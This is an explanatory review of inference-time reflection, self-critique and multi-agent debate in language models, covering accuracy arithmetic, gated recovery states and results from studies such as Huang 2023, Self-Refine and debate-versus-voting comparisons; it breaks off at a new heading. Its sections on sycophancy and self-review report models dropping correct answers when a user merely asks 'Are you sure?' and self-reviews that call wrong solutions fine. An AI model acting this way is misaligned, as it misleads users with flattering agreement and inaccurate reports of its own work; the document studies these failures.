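# Reflection, self-critique and debate at inference time, and whether to confine them to an explicit recovery state

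## The three methods and what a recovery state adds

A large language model's first answer is sometimes wrong in a way that a second look could fix. Since about 2023, researchers have published many procedures that make the model take that second look. In reflection, the model writes down why an attempt failed and then tries again. In self-critique, it reviews its own draft and revises it. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. All three are inference-time methods, meaning that they use extra computation when someone runs a trained model and do not change its weights, the numbers that training produced.

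Many recent models already backtrack in the reasoning they write before answering. The three methods start later, once there is an answer to reconsider. This makes them useful but also risky, because they may change an answer that was right. A designer therefore has to decide whether the extra pass should run on every task, only when a warning sign appears, or only inside a recovery state. A recovery state is a named mode with its own rules for when the model enters and leaves, what it may do there, and how much compute it may use.

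### One question, three methods

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reprint a school math problem that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, first answered correctly and then changed to a wrong answer. Terry eats two yogurts a day, and yogurts cost $5 for four. How much does he spend in 30 days? He needs 60 yogurts, or 15 packs, so the answer is $75.

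The experiment used self-critique in three prompts: answer the question, review the answer for problems, and answer again in light of them. GPT-3.5 first answered 75 dollars, which was correct. In its review, it correctly wrote that one pack lasts two days and that this comes to 2.50 dollars a day. It then multiplied the daily cost by the 15 two-day periods in the month and got 37.50 dollars. It apologised for its first answer, and at the third prompt it repeated the wrong figure. In a question about gift bags from the same appendix, the review changed a wrong answer of 18 dollars to the right one, 24. The model received no new information between its first and last answers, whether from a calculator, a price list or a person. Huang and colleagues call this setting intrinsic self-correction. The general loop comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which one model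 drafts, comments on the draft and rewrites it until a stop condition holds, with a maximum of four rounds in the paper's experiments.

Reflection starts from a failed attempt. Suppose the model's first answer for Terry's bill had been 37.50 dollars. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an evaluator marks the attempt as failed. The model then writes a short lesson, perhaps "I multiplied a daily cost by a number of two-day periods", and stores it in a memory that usually holds one to three lessons. It starts the problem afresh with the lesson in its context, and the loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt or the trials run out.

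Success depends on the evaluator. For household tasks in a text game, Shinn and colleagues used a hand-written rule that triggered reflection when the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times in a row, or took more than 30 actions. For question answering, they compared each attempt with the correct answer. That works in an experiment but not in a deployed system, because anyone who already had the correct answer would not need the model. Whether a method uses external feedback matters more than its name. External feedback is evidence that the model did not produce by rereading its own work, such as a test result or a tool's output.

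The names are used loosely. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a workflow "reflection" when a second role criticises and rewrites a solution without any failure signal, which is self-critique by the definitions above.

Suppose three copies of a model debate a problem and first answer 75, 75 and 37.50 dollars. Each copy receives the others' working and gives an updated answer. The third copy may notice that it mixed up days and packs, or the other two may adopt its wrong figure because the explanation is confident. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mostly ran three copies for two rounds, and they print a real exchange about counting gems in a chest. One copy answers 225 and the other 595, which is correct. After reading the exchange, the first copy changes its answer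 to 560, which is still wrong, and it reaches 595 only in the following round. Voting, also called self-consistency, is a related method that takes less compute. It samples several independent answers and takes the most common, without showing any copy the others' answers. Debate of this kind aims to produce a better answer. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, analyse a different kind of AI debate, a method of supervision in which two AI systems argue over an output so that a human judge can decide whether it is correct.

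### What an extra pass does to accuracy

Whichever method supplies it, an extra pass works on two separate groups of answers. Let A be the share of questions the model gets right at first. Among the wrong answers, a share 1 − A of the total, the pass makes a share r right; r is the repair rate. Among the right answers it makes a share h wrong, and h is the damage rate. Right answers that stay right leave the score alone, and so do wrong answers that stay wrong or turn into other wrong answers. Accuracy therefore changes by

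(1 − A)r − Ah

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, reached the same decomposition by sorting answers according to whether they were right or wrong before and after revision, but they track 1 − h, the share of right answers that stay right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the decomposition in the form above.

If A = 0.80, r = 0.30 and h = 0.10, a model given 1,000 questions initially gets 800 right and 200 wrong. The pass repairs 60 of the wrong answers and breaks 80 of the right ones, so accuracy falls to 78%. The pass is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to break a right one, but it still lowers accuracy because there are four times as many right answers to break. It raises accuracy only when A is below r/(r + h), which is 75% here.

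Starting accuracy can matter more than either the repair rate or the damage rate. Zhang measured 29 open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B, tested on the school word problems in GSM8K, repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 19.1% of its right ones. The larger Llama-3.1-70B, tested on the yes-or-no reading questions in BoolQ, also repaired 35.0% and broke only 5.4%. Yet the 8B model, which started at 17% accuracy, gained 25.5 points, while the 70B model, which started at 89%, lost 1.1. A revision step that helps a weak model can therefore lower accuracy when a stronger model replaces it, unless the damage rate falls enough.

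Asking a model for more repair can increase damage too. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for errors, instead of just asking the question again, its average repair rate on three benchmarks rose from 29% to 49%, but its damage rate also rose, from 9% to 32%.

Measured rates can also mislead. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, examined a 14.5-point gain that Qwen3.5-9B made on multiple-choice exam questions after an unconditional second pass. Only 0.8 of those points came from cases where the scoring program could read both answers. Nearly all the rest came from cases where it could not read the first answer, so the second pass mostly fixed formatting rather than reasoning.

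Repeating the pass does not help in the example if the rates stay constant. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the general recurrence for a single question. With constant r and h, the probability of a right answer converges to r/(r + h) from any starting point. In the example, accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, then 76.8%, then 76.1%, and continues towards 75%. A model that began at 60% would climb towards the same 75%. In practice, the rates change between rounds. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that one DeepSeek model had little left to gain after the first round, while GPT-3.5 kept repairing errors through the third. Even so, a loop without a stopping rule has no particular tendency to stop at its most accurate round.

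### Adding a gate

A gate is a test that decides whether the extra pass runs. It could be a threshold on the model's confidence, a disagreement among sampled answers or a failed program test. It has two rates of its own. The detection rate d is the share of wrong answers on which it fires, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of right answers on which it fires. Only answers that set off the gate can change, so the change in accuracy becomes

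(1 − A)dr − Afh

This assumes that r and h are the same on the gated cases as on all cases. With d = 0.70 and f = 0.20, the gate fires on 140 of the 200 wrong answers and 160 of the 800 right ones. The pass then repairs 42 answers and breaks 16, which leaves 826 correct out of 1,000, or 82.6%. The table compares this with the alternatives, including a gate that fires on a random 30% of answers and so runs the pass just as often.

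| Policy, for 1,000 answers | Extra passes | Repaired | Broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every first answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| Revise every answer | 1,000 | 60 | 80 | 78.0% |
| Random gate | 300 | 18 | 24 | 79.4% |
| Gate with d = 0.70, f = 0.20 | 300 | 42 | 16 | 82.6% |
| Perfect gate | 200 | 60 | 0 | 86.0% |

A random gate has d = f = q, so the formula reduces to q times the ungated change, q[(1 − A)r − Ah]. Since q lies between 0 and 1, the gate shrinks gains and losses alike but cannot turn a loss into a gain. To do that, a gate has to distinguish wrong answers from right ones by a definite margin. Chen and colleagues show that a gate improves accuracy only if d/f exceeds Ah/((1 − A)r). In the example, the threshold is 1.33 and the gate's ratio is 3.5. They also ran a random gate with a matched firing rate as a baseline, which is sensible because merely revising less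 often can look like good judgement when the revisions are bad.

The other limit is the pass that follows the gate. It can fix only 30% of the errors it receives, so even a perfect gate adds only six points, as the last row of the table shows.

To be justified, a gate must also beat revising every answer. Compared with revising everything, the gate in the example prevents 64 breakages and gives up 18 repairs. Where revision mostly helps, the repairs a gate gives up outnumber the breakages it prevents. Zhang reports a case of each kind. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised them all and 86.0% with a gate. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B went from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference, by revising everything, but stayed at 56.1% with its gate. Zhang labels the gate results exploratory because the surviving records do not establish that every gate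 was tested on fresh data. The results still illustrate that spotting a wrong answer is a different task from predicting whether revision will help, since an answer can be clearly doubtful and still be wrong after repeated revision.

The formula assumes that the repair rate r and the damage rate h are the same on flagged cases as they are overall. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes that calculation slips, which made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's, are easy to fix on review, while errors in setting up a problem are hard to fix. If so, a gate that mostly catches slips will have a higher repair rate than the overall r, and one that mostly catches misread problems will have a lower rate. The damage rate probably changes too. If the gate fires on low confidence, the right answers it flags are the less certain ones, which a review may overturn more easily. If the review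 breaks 30% of those answers instead of 10%, it breaks 48 and repairs 42, and accuracy is 79.4%, the same as with the random gate. Only the random gate is sure to meet the formula's assumption, because it draws a fair sample. For any other gate, somebody has to measure r and h on the cases where it fires.

### Three arrangements

The systems in this field fall into three arrangements, according to what surrounds the extra pass.

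An always-on system runs the pass on every answer and stops after a set number of rounds, or when the model reports that nothing needs changing. A gated system runs the same pass only when a test fires, and the result replaces the first answer. In a system with a recovery state, the test opens a separate mode, and rules determine what happens until the mode closes. These rules are usually in the harness, the ordinary program code that calls the model and handles its output. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), distinguishes monitoring, which means judging how the work is going, from control, which means changing course in response. In these terms, always-on revision is control with hardly any monitoring, a gate adds the monitoring, and a recovery state limits the control.

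A recovery state has five parts. Recent systems contain some or all of them, under various names.

1. The entry test. A bare threshold is already an entry test, so what a state can add here is a reason for entry. *RegenHarness* (2026), a harness for robots, sorts failures into classes and attaches a sequence of responses to each: a robot that cannot find its target looks again and then changes its viewpoint, while one that is making no progress plans the next stretch afresh.

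2. The permitted repair actions. Once a bare threshold has fired, the model may rewrite anything. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) allows eight actions, among them retrying, replanning, escalating and terminating. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) fixes the order as well. Its code keeps a recovery record for each step, refuses to patch a step before a retry, and refuses to replan before a patch.

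3. The budget. A threshold can fire again on every new answer, with no end in sight. *StateRAG* (2026), which answers questions from documents it retrieves, permits at most two recovery episodes for each question and at most two auxiliary calls in each episode.

4. The exit test. A simple gate has none, because the revision becomes the answer whether or not it fixed anything. *Sentry* (2026) instructs a verifier to judge whether the exact failure that triggered the repair is gone, and not to settle for general success at the task. If a system had sent Terry's bill to recovery for mixing up days and packs, the exit question would be whether the units now agree.

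5. The fallback. When repair fails in a gated system, the failed repair goes out anyway. A recovery state specifies something else: the first answer, an earlier saved state of the files, an abstention, a person. In *RegenHarness* an exhausted budget forces the system to escalate or terminate.

On short questions, the extra parts may not add much accuracy over a gate alone. Suppose the exit test in the running example passes 90% of the repaired answers and half of the broken ones, and the fallback restores the first answer whenever a revision fails the test. With these invented but fairly generous pass rates, about 38 repairs and 8 breakages survive, and accuracy is 83.0% instead of 82.6%. The exit test also saves no computation here, since the model has already written the revision. The extra parts should matter more when an agent edits files or moves a robot arm. There a bad repair changes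 the surroundings, and the next attempt has to start from that changed state. The formula above treats each answer as a separate item, so it no longer describes the damage.

### The thesis and its weak point

The proposal to confine reflection, self-critique and debate to a recovery state has no single author, but its parts make a coherent case. The three methods cannot damage answers that never enter the state. The designer knows the maximum compute in advance, which neither an open-ended loop nor a bare threshold allows. Each entry also leaves a record that a person can audit. *RegenHarness*, for example, logs the failure, the earlier attempts, the evidence and the remaining budget before it plans another try, so its code can forbid repeating the same failed action without new evidence. If repair fails, the system falls back on an action that its designers chose beforehand.

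The recovery state can only help with errors that the entry test detects. In the worked example, a fairly good entry test missed 60 of the 200 wrong answers, so no budget, exit test or fallback could correct them. *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026), which built and tested a controller with an explicit RECOVER regime, found that models accepted wrong answers in at least 76% of cases when they did the checking themselves. With d = 0.24, the formula gives the example a gain of at most 1.4 points, and that requires no false alarms. The gain disappears once the false-alarm rate passes 18%. The state would still use little compute and be well documented, but the entry test would miss 152 of the 200 errors. A failed program test or a tool's error message can also serve as the entry test. Because these signals come from outside the model, the recovery state then has their detection and false-alarm rates instead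 of the model's own.

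## Self-critique on every answer

The most direct way to use self-critique is to run it on every answer. No test keeps right answers out of review, so the result depends almost entirely on how good the review is. Early experiments gave opposite results on review quality, partly because they used different kinds of task.

### Self-Refine

Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, uses three prompts to the same model. The first produces a draft. The second produces feedback, and its worked examples steer the model towards naming a specific flaw and a specific remedy. For instance, given a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the model wrote that the loop was slow and supplied the formula that replaces it. The third prompt produces a new version and includes all the earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model has a record of its past mistakes. Feedback and revision alternate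 until they reach a round limit or the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a score.

Normally the last version becomes the answer. Acronyms sometimes got worse from one attempt to the next, so the program kept a version with the highest score instead. For one title, the model scored its four attempts 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25.

Gains were large on the writing tasks, which people or GPT-4 judged. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first drafts, and its score for acronyms rose from 30.4% to 56.0%. Judges still preferred refined outputs when each competed against four unrefined ones, so the benefit did not come merely from having more attempts. Results were more mixed on tasks that a program could score. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, but its accuracy on the GSM8K math problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's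 did not change.

A dialogue reply is seldom simply right or wrong. A reviewer can nearly always find something to add, and a clumsy revision makes the reply only slightly worse. In a math problem, the reviewer first has to notice an error, and a clumsy revision can make a correct answer wrong. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the math solutions was that everything looked good, although about 25% of all the solutions were wrong. Even if every objection had been to a wrong solution, the review would have caught less than a quarter of the errors. Madaan and colleagues read 35 failed refinements of code and math and attributed 61% to feedback that proposed an unsuitable fix, 33% to feedback that misplaced the error, and 6% to a bad rewrite based on good feedback.

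One of the large gains also came partly from the prompts. The task required sentences that included 20 to 30 listed words, but the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, while the feedback prompt had the model look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues moved the requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the words in its first draft, compared with the 67.0% that Self-Refine had reached after revision. A further self-correction pass lowered coverage to 75.1%. For the same reason, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses generic feedback prompts in its Self-Refine baseline.

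### Huang's experiment and the answer key

Huang and colleagues ran their main experiment on questions with checkable answers from GSM8K, CommonSenseQA and HotpotQA. CommonSenseQA has five-option questions about everyday knowledge. HotpotQA's questions require facts from several articles, and the models had to answer them from memory. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on 1,319 GSM8K questions, 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions and 100 HotpotQA questions. They tested the other models on samples of 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA.

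GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the prompts that turned a correct answer about Terry's yogurt bill into a wrong one, including the instruction to "find problems with your answer". GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B received a milder review prompt, which stated that the answer might be correct or incorrect. Each model reviewed and revised its answers twice.

| Model and dataset | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 | Revised with an answer key |
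|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | – |
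| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | – |

No model gained on any dataset without the answer key. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept 74.7% of its first answers through both rounds, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. On CommonSenseQA, its accuracy fell so far that the first round must have turned at least half of its right answers into wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that dataset tend to look somewhat relevant, so a model told to find a problem with its answer easily switches to another option.

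The last column shows the results when a program compared each answer with the answer key and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong. The key identifies every wrong answer, but a deployed system doesn't have one. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier reports of successful self-correction on these datasets, including Reflexion's results on HotpotQA, relied on this kind of check. Madaan and colleagues had seen the same effect on a smaller scale. GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points on GSM8K when a key selected the wrong solutions for revision, and nothing without the key.

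The answer key reveals even more on multiple-choice questions. A model told that its choice was wrong can guess among the other four options, and then among the last three if it is wrong again. It will find the right option half the time within these two rounds. Guessing alone would lift GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% on CommonSenseQA, most of the way to the 89.7% in the table.

### Prompt wording and temperature

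Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argued that Huang's setup had caused the losses. They objected to the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. When a model reviews its first answer, this randomness flips some of its verdicts. Because most first answers are better than chance, random flips break more answers than they repair. They also objected to the wording of the prompt, because an instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some.

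Their own review prompt has the model check whether the response is the most appropriate answer and then answer the original question. With this prompt and a temperature of zero, average accuracy on up to six benchmarks rose by 0.6 to 1.1 points for all four models they tested. Their counts for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA show where the improvement over Huang's prompt came from.

| Review prompt, at temperature zero | Right answers made wrong | Wrong answers made right | Accuracy after review |
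|---|---|---|---|
| "Find problems" | 149 of 927 | 32 of 294 | 66.3% |
| Asks whether the answer is correct | 57 of 927 | 16 of 294 | 72.6% |
| Neutral verification | 11 of 927 | 12 of 294 | 76.0% |

The neutral prompt cut the damage rate from 16% to about 1%, mainly because GPT-3.5 almost stopped changing its answers. The repair rate also fell, from 11% to 4%. After two extra model calls on each of 1,221 questions, GPT-3.5 had one more correct answer than it started with.

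Temperature explains much less than wording does. With the "find problems" prompt, GPT-3.5 lost 8.8 points at a temperature of 1 and still lost 7.6 at zero. Huang's GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 runs were already at zero. Neutral wording doesn't prevent losses in every model either. Huang and colleagues also tried "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." With that prompt, GPT-4-Turbo got only one fewer question right out of 200 on GSM8K, but Llama-2 fell from 64% to 24% on CommonSenseQA after one round. Liu and colleagues would object that the word "correct" is suggestive, and their middle row supports this for GPT-3.5, but it seems unlikely that one word accounts for 40 points.

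The best result in the reply is GPT-4's on CommonSenseQA at temperature zero. It corrected seven of its 200 answers and changed no correct answer to a wrong one, which raised its accuracy from 81% to 84.5%. However, its first answers scored between 84.5% and 86.5% at five of the six higher temperatures that Liu and colleagues tried, so the zero-temperature run may just have started low.

So the prompt caused much of Huang's larger losses, but better prompts produced a gain of only about one point. Some later designs explicitly let the model keep its answer during the revision step. For example, the prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model to maintain its original logic if the critique found no errors.

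### A challenge with no evidence in it

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tests how models respond when a user doubts their answer without critiquing it. In the FlipFlop experiment, a model answers a classification question, a simulated user sends a short challenge, and the model confirms or changes its answer. Across 67,640 such experiments with ten models and seven tasks, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

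Models abandoned right answers even under the mildest challenges, which offered no evidence about the answer. When asked "Are you sure?", they abandoned 24.8% of their right answers, and their scores fell by an average of 8.1 points. "I don't think so, are you sure?" raised the share to 54.4% and the drop to 22.9 points.

Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the models had some information about which answers were wrong. GPT-4's accuracy still fell by 6.4 points from its initial 88.4%. It changed 10.4% of its right answers, which lowered its accuracy by about nine points. It also changed 30.3% of its wrong answers, but a changed answer can still be wrong, and the overall fall implies that these changes regained only about three points.

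Some of this is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user. A harness usually sends its automatic review request in the same place as a user's message, so the model may respond as it would to a user's complaint, even though no user has complained.

### An error in the model's own words

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 that mostly answered at once or after a short explanation. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and often stop to check a step. If a model can learn to reconsider, the early failures might be due more to how the earlier models were trained than to self-critique itself.

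In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether 14 open models without reasoning training would correct the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, in the user's message and at the start of their own reply, which they then continued. Tsui defines the blind spot as one minus the ratio of the success rate on errors in the model's reply to the success rate on errors in the user's message, so a model that corrected both equally often would score zero. The average was 64.5%, which means that models corrected an error in their own reply roughly a third as often as the identical error in the user's message. They could evidently have corrected many of the errors they left in their own replies.

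Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% with no training. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used in post-training. In several ordinary collections, the median example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while in two large sets of reasoning traces it contains 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%, and full reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

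Tsui also compared the internal activity of two models when an error was the user's and when it was their own. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for user errors made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" hardly shifted the activity in that direction, so it seems to work differently.

Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so its scores measure how often models correct wrong answers but not how often they abandon right ones. A word that makes a model doubt everything would do very well here and badly in the FlipFlop experiment. The errors are also mostly planted. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had made on their own as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. At those rates, a model that is right 80% of the time could gain at most about two points of accuracy from having its drafts relabelled as somebody else's, before subtracting any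 right answers that it then rejects.

### Reflection inside the reasoning

Reasoning models do much of their self-checking before the user sees anything. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions to math problems from each of eight reasoning models, the largest of which was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Another model marked every line of working that stated a possible final answer, and human checkers agreed with 94% of the marks they sampled. The researchers counted everything after the first such line as reflection.

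More than 90% of reflections did not change the answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

That 2% understates how useful reflection is, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. In a better comparison from the same paper, Kang and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B off at its first candidate answer, and its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Letting it continue therefore recovered 3.8 of the 19.1 points it would otherwise have lost, about a fifth. The program that cut it off sometimes misjudges what counts as an answer, so the real share may be lower. Still, the net effect is positive, which was never true of Huang's prompted reviews.

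Kang and colleagues also built a gate for this process. A small model reads only the question and predicts whether reflection will be useful. If so, the program stops the reasoning at the third candidate answer, and if not, it stops at the first. This saved 24.5% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points compared with letting the model finish. Gating learned reflection can therefore save tokens, but nothing in these results suggests that it would make the answers more accurate.

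Training on reflective examples helps mainly by improving the model's first answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on correct solutions cut at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on the longest versions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. They also varied the share of training examples in which reflection had corrected a mistake, from none to all, and found no clear difference. After a wrong candidate, the next one was right about 4% to 6% of the time whatever the mix.

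This looks inconsistent with Tsui's finding that examples of correction remove most of the blind spot. The likely explanation is that Tsui planted errors, many of them easy to spot, while Kang's models had to find mistakes that their own reasoning had just produced. Training can teach a model to check its work without enabling it to find the errors it missed.

Other studies count changes of direction instead of repeated answers. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that these changes are rare and that solutions containing one are generally less accurate. Some of that gap may arise because models change direction more when a problem is going badly. *AhaPro* (2026) counts the moments when a model uses a phrase like "wait" and tries to adjust its reasoning. It finds 0.53 per problem on picture-and-word puzzles, 0.32 on competition math from AIME 2024 and 0.03 on the easier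 MATH500 set. Kang and colleagues, however, saw more reflection on easy problems. Both findings can be true because a model that has solved an easy problem often restates its answer several times, which Kang's method counts but *AhaPro*'s may not. *AhaPro* also includes an example in which the model reaches a better line of reasoning and then abandons it. A system that always takes the latest version would lose that improvement, as Self-Refine would have with its acronyms.

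### Early findings that still hold

When a harness adds a review step, models can still change right answers to wrong ones, as Zhang's 2026 tests on BoolQ showed. Reflection that a model learned in training does not seem to pose this risk in the same form, at least on math. Models still find few of their own errors unaided. According to a summary in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Li (2026) found that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones do. A reasoning model has usually checked its answer already, so asking it to check again will probably turn up even fewer errors.

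Huang's warning about answer keys still applies. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) lets Qwen3-8B retry HotpotQA questions up to five times, using the correct answer to decide when to retry. Zhou tested whether a stricter form of reflection would help. In one condition, the model explained its failure freely. In the other, software forced it to choose one of five error types, such as a wrong source passage or a faulty inference, and to write a rule for correcting it. Accuracy on 100 questions was 50% with free explanations and 38% with the stricter format, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

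In 96 of the 100 cases, the model first diagnosed its error as only a formatting mistake, and in 58 it repeated that diagnosis on every trial. Some of these diagnoses may have been correct, because the answer matching was strict. But several recovery-state designs choose the repair by the type of failure, and if they had relied on a model like this one to identify the type, nearly every case would have gone to the formatting repair.

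## Debate on every question, compared with voting

A model reviewing its own draft often misses its mistakes. Debate could help, because another copy of the model may have reached its answer by a different route and may catch what the first one missed. But debating every question takes several times as much compute as producing a single answer, and some of the gain comes from having several copies answer the question. Much of the research since 2023 has focused on how much the exchange itself contributes.

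### The original protocol

In Du and colleagues' protocol, the copies answer separately and then revise for a fixed number of rounds, each time reading the others' full answers from the previous round. Nobody judges the arguments. The copies usually converge on one answer, and if they don't, later implementations take the majority answer.

The copies changed their answers less readily when the request offered the other copies' opinions as additional advice than when it asked for an update based on those opinions. This led to longer debates and better final answers. Du and colleagues found the models rather agreeable in general and suspected that training on human feedback was the reason.

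The main experiments used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. The arithmetic task was to evaluate an expression with six two-digit numbers. The chess score is a chess program's estimate of the advantage that the suggested move gives.

| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school math | Chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% | 91.4 |
| Self-critique | 72.1% | 75.0% | 102.1 |
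| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% | 102.2 |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% | 122.9 |

Debate scored highest on all three tasks, and its lead over the vote was large in arithmetic. Its four-point lead on the school problems is barely larger than the two scores' margins of error, 3.5 and 3.9 points. The vote also used fewer answers, since three copies debating for two rounds write at least six. Debate raised accuracy on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark from 63.9% to 71.1%, but Du and colleagues reported no vote on those questions. They also printed cases in which every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers can't do.

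Newer models have little room to improve on the same school math problems. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reran the protocol on GSM8K with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of its starting value in every round.

### Why a vote is the right comparison

Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time and its errors are independent across samples. A majority of three copies will then be right 78.4% of the time, and a majority of five will be right 83.7% of the time. Real copies share many errors, so the true gain is smaller, but it requires no discussion. Anyone who compares a debate with a single answer also credits the discussion with the gain from voting.

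A fair test gives debate and voting the same amount of computation. A simpler test compares the debate's final answers with a vote on the debaters' first answers. This favours debate, because its later rounds use computation that the vote doesn't get. If debate still loses, it is unlikely to win against a vote given equal computation.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate among five copies of a model with a vote on their first answers, using seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single answer, 73.8% after two rounds of debate, and 76.9% for the vote. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.3% and 72.4%. Both models did worse after five rounds of debate than after two. Letting each copy see only some of the others' answers made little difference, and having one central copy merge the answers was usually worse.

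The Qwen average depends heavily on arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two-round debate scored 76%, below the 81% of a single answer. Over the other six benchmarks, voting and debate each average about 73%. For Llama, voting still leads by 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded. So for these models, debate sometimes reduced accuracy and otherwise did about as well as voting, while using more compute. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods scored nearly the same on the two benchmarks tested. Debate beat voting on medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%, when each copy of the model had a different professional role.

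### Why agreement adds nothing by itself

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of a debater. Each copy keeps a tally of support for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to that answer's tally. It then adds one unit to an answer's tally for each copy in the group that gave that answer.

Say a copy's tally holds six units for the right answer and four for wrong ones, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time, and the other copies are equally good. It sees five answers, including its own. On average three of them are right, and the tally becomes nine units out of 15, which is still 60%. A lucky round with five right answers would lift the copy to 11 out of 15, and an unlucky one with none would drop it to six out of 15. In general, a copy that has belief p in the right answer and a total tally of S, and that sees n answers, has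 an expected new belief of

(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

Such a process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Individual debates move towards the truth or away from it, but these movements average to zero.

Debate can make the majority vote less accurate even if the average accuracy of the copies doesn't change. In the earlier example, three independent copies that are each right 70% of the time produce a majority that is right 78.4% of the time. If debate brings all three to the same answer without raising their average accuracy, the majority is right only 70% of the time, because voting can't correct an error that every copy shares.

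The result assumes that the copies a debater listens to are, on average, as good as the debater and, more importantly, that debaters only count answers. A copy that could tell a sound derivation from a flawed one would give more weight to the right answers, and its expected accuracy would rise. The theorem therefore shows that a debate gains nothing if the debaters merely conform, but it leaves open whether argument can help. In the experiments, the average copy's accuracy was nearly flat from round to round, which is consistent with debaters merely conforming.

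Choi and colleagues also tried to bias debate toward correct answers. When a program with the answer key locked every right answer, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. As with self-critique, a deployed system has no such key. Two practical substitutes used the previous round's majority answer instead. One let a copy keep its answer if it agreed with the majority, and the other made copies adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. With two rounds, each raised Qwen's average from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% it gets by voting once without debate.

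### How groups lose right answers

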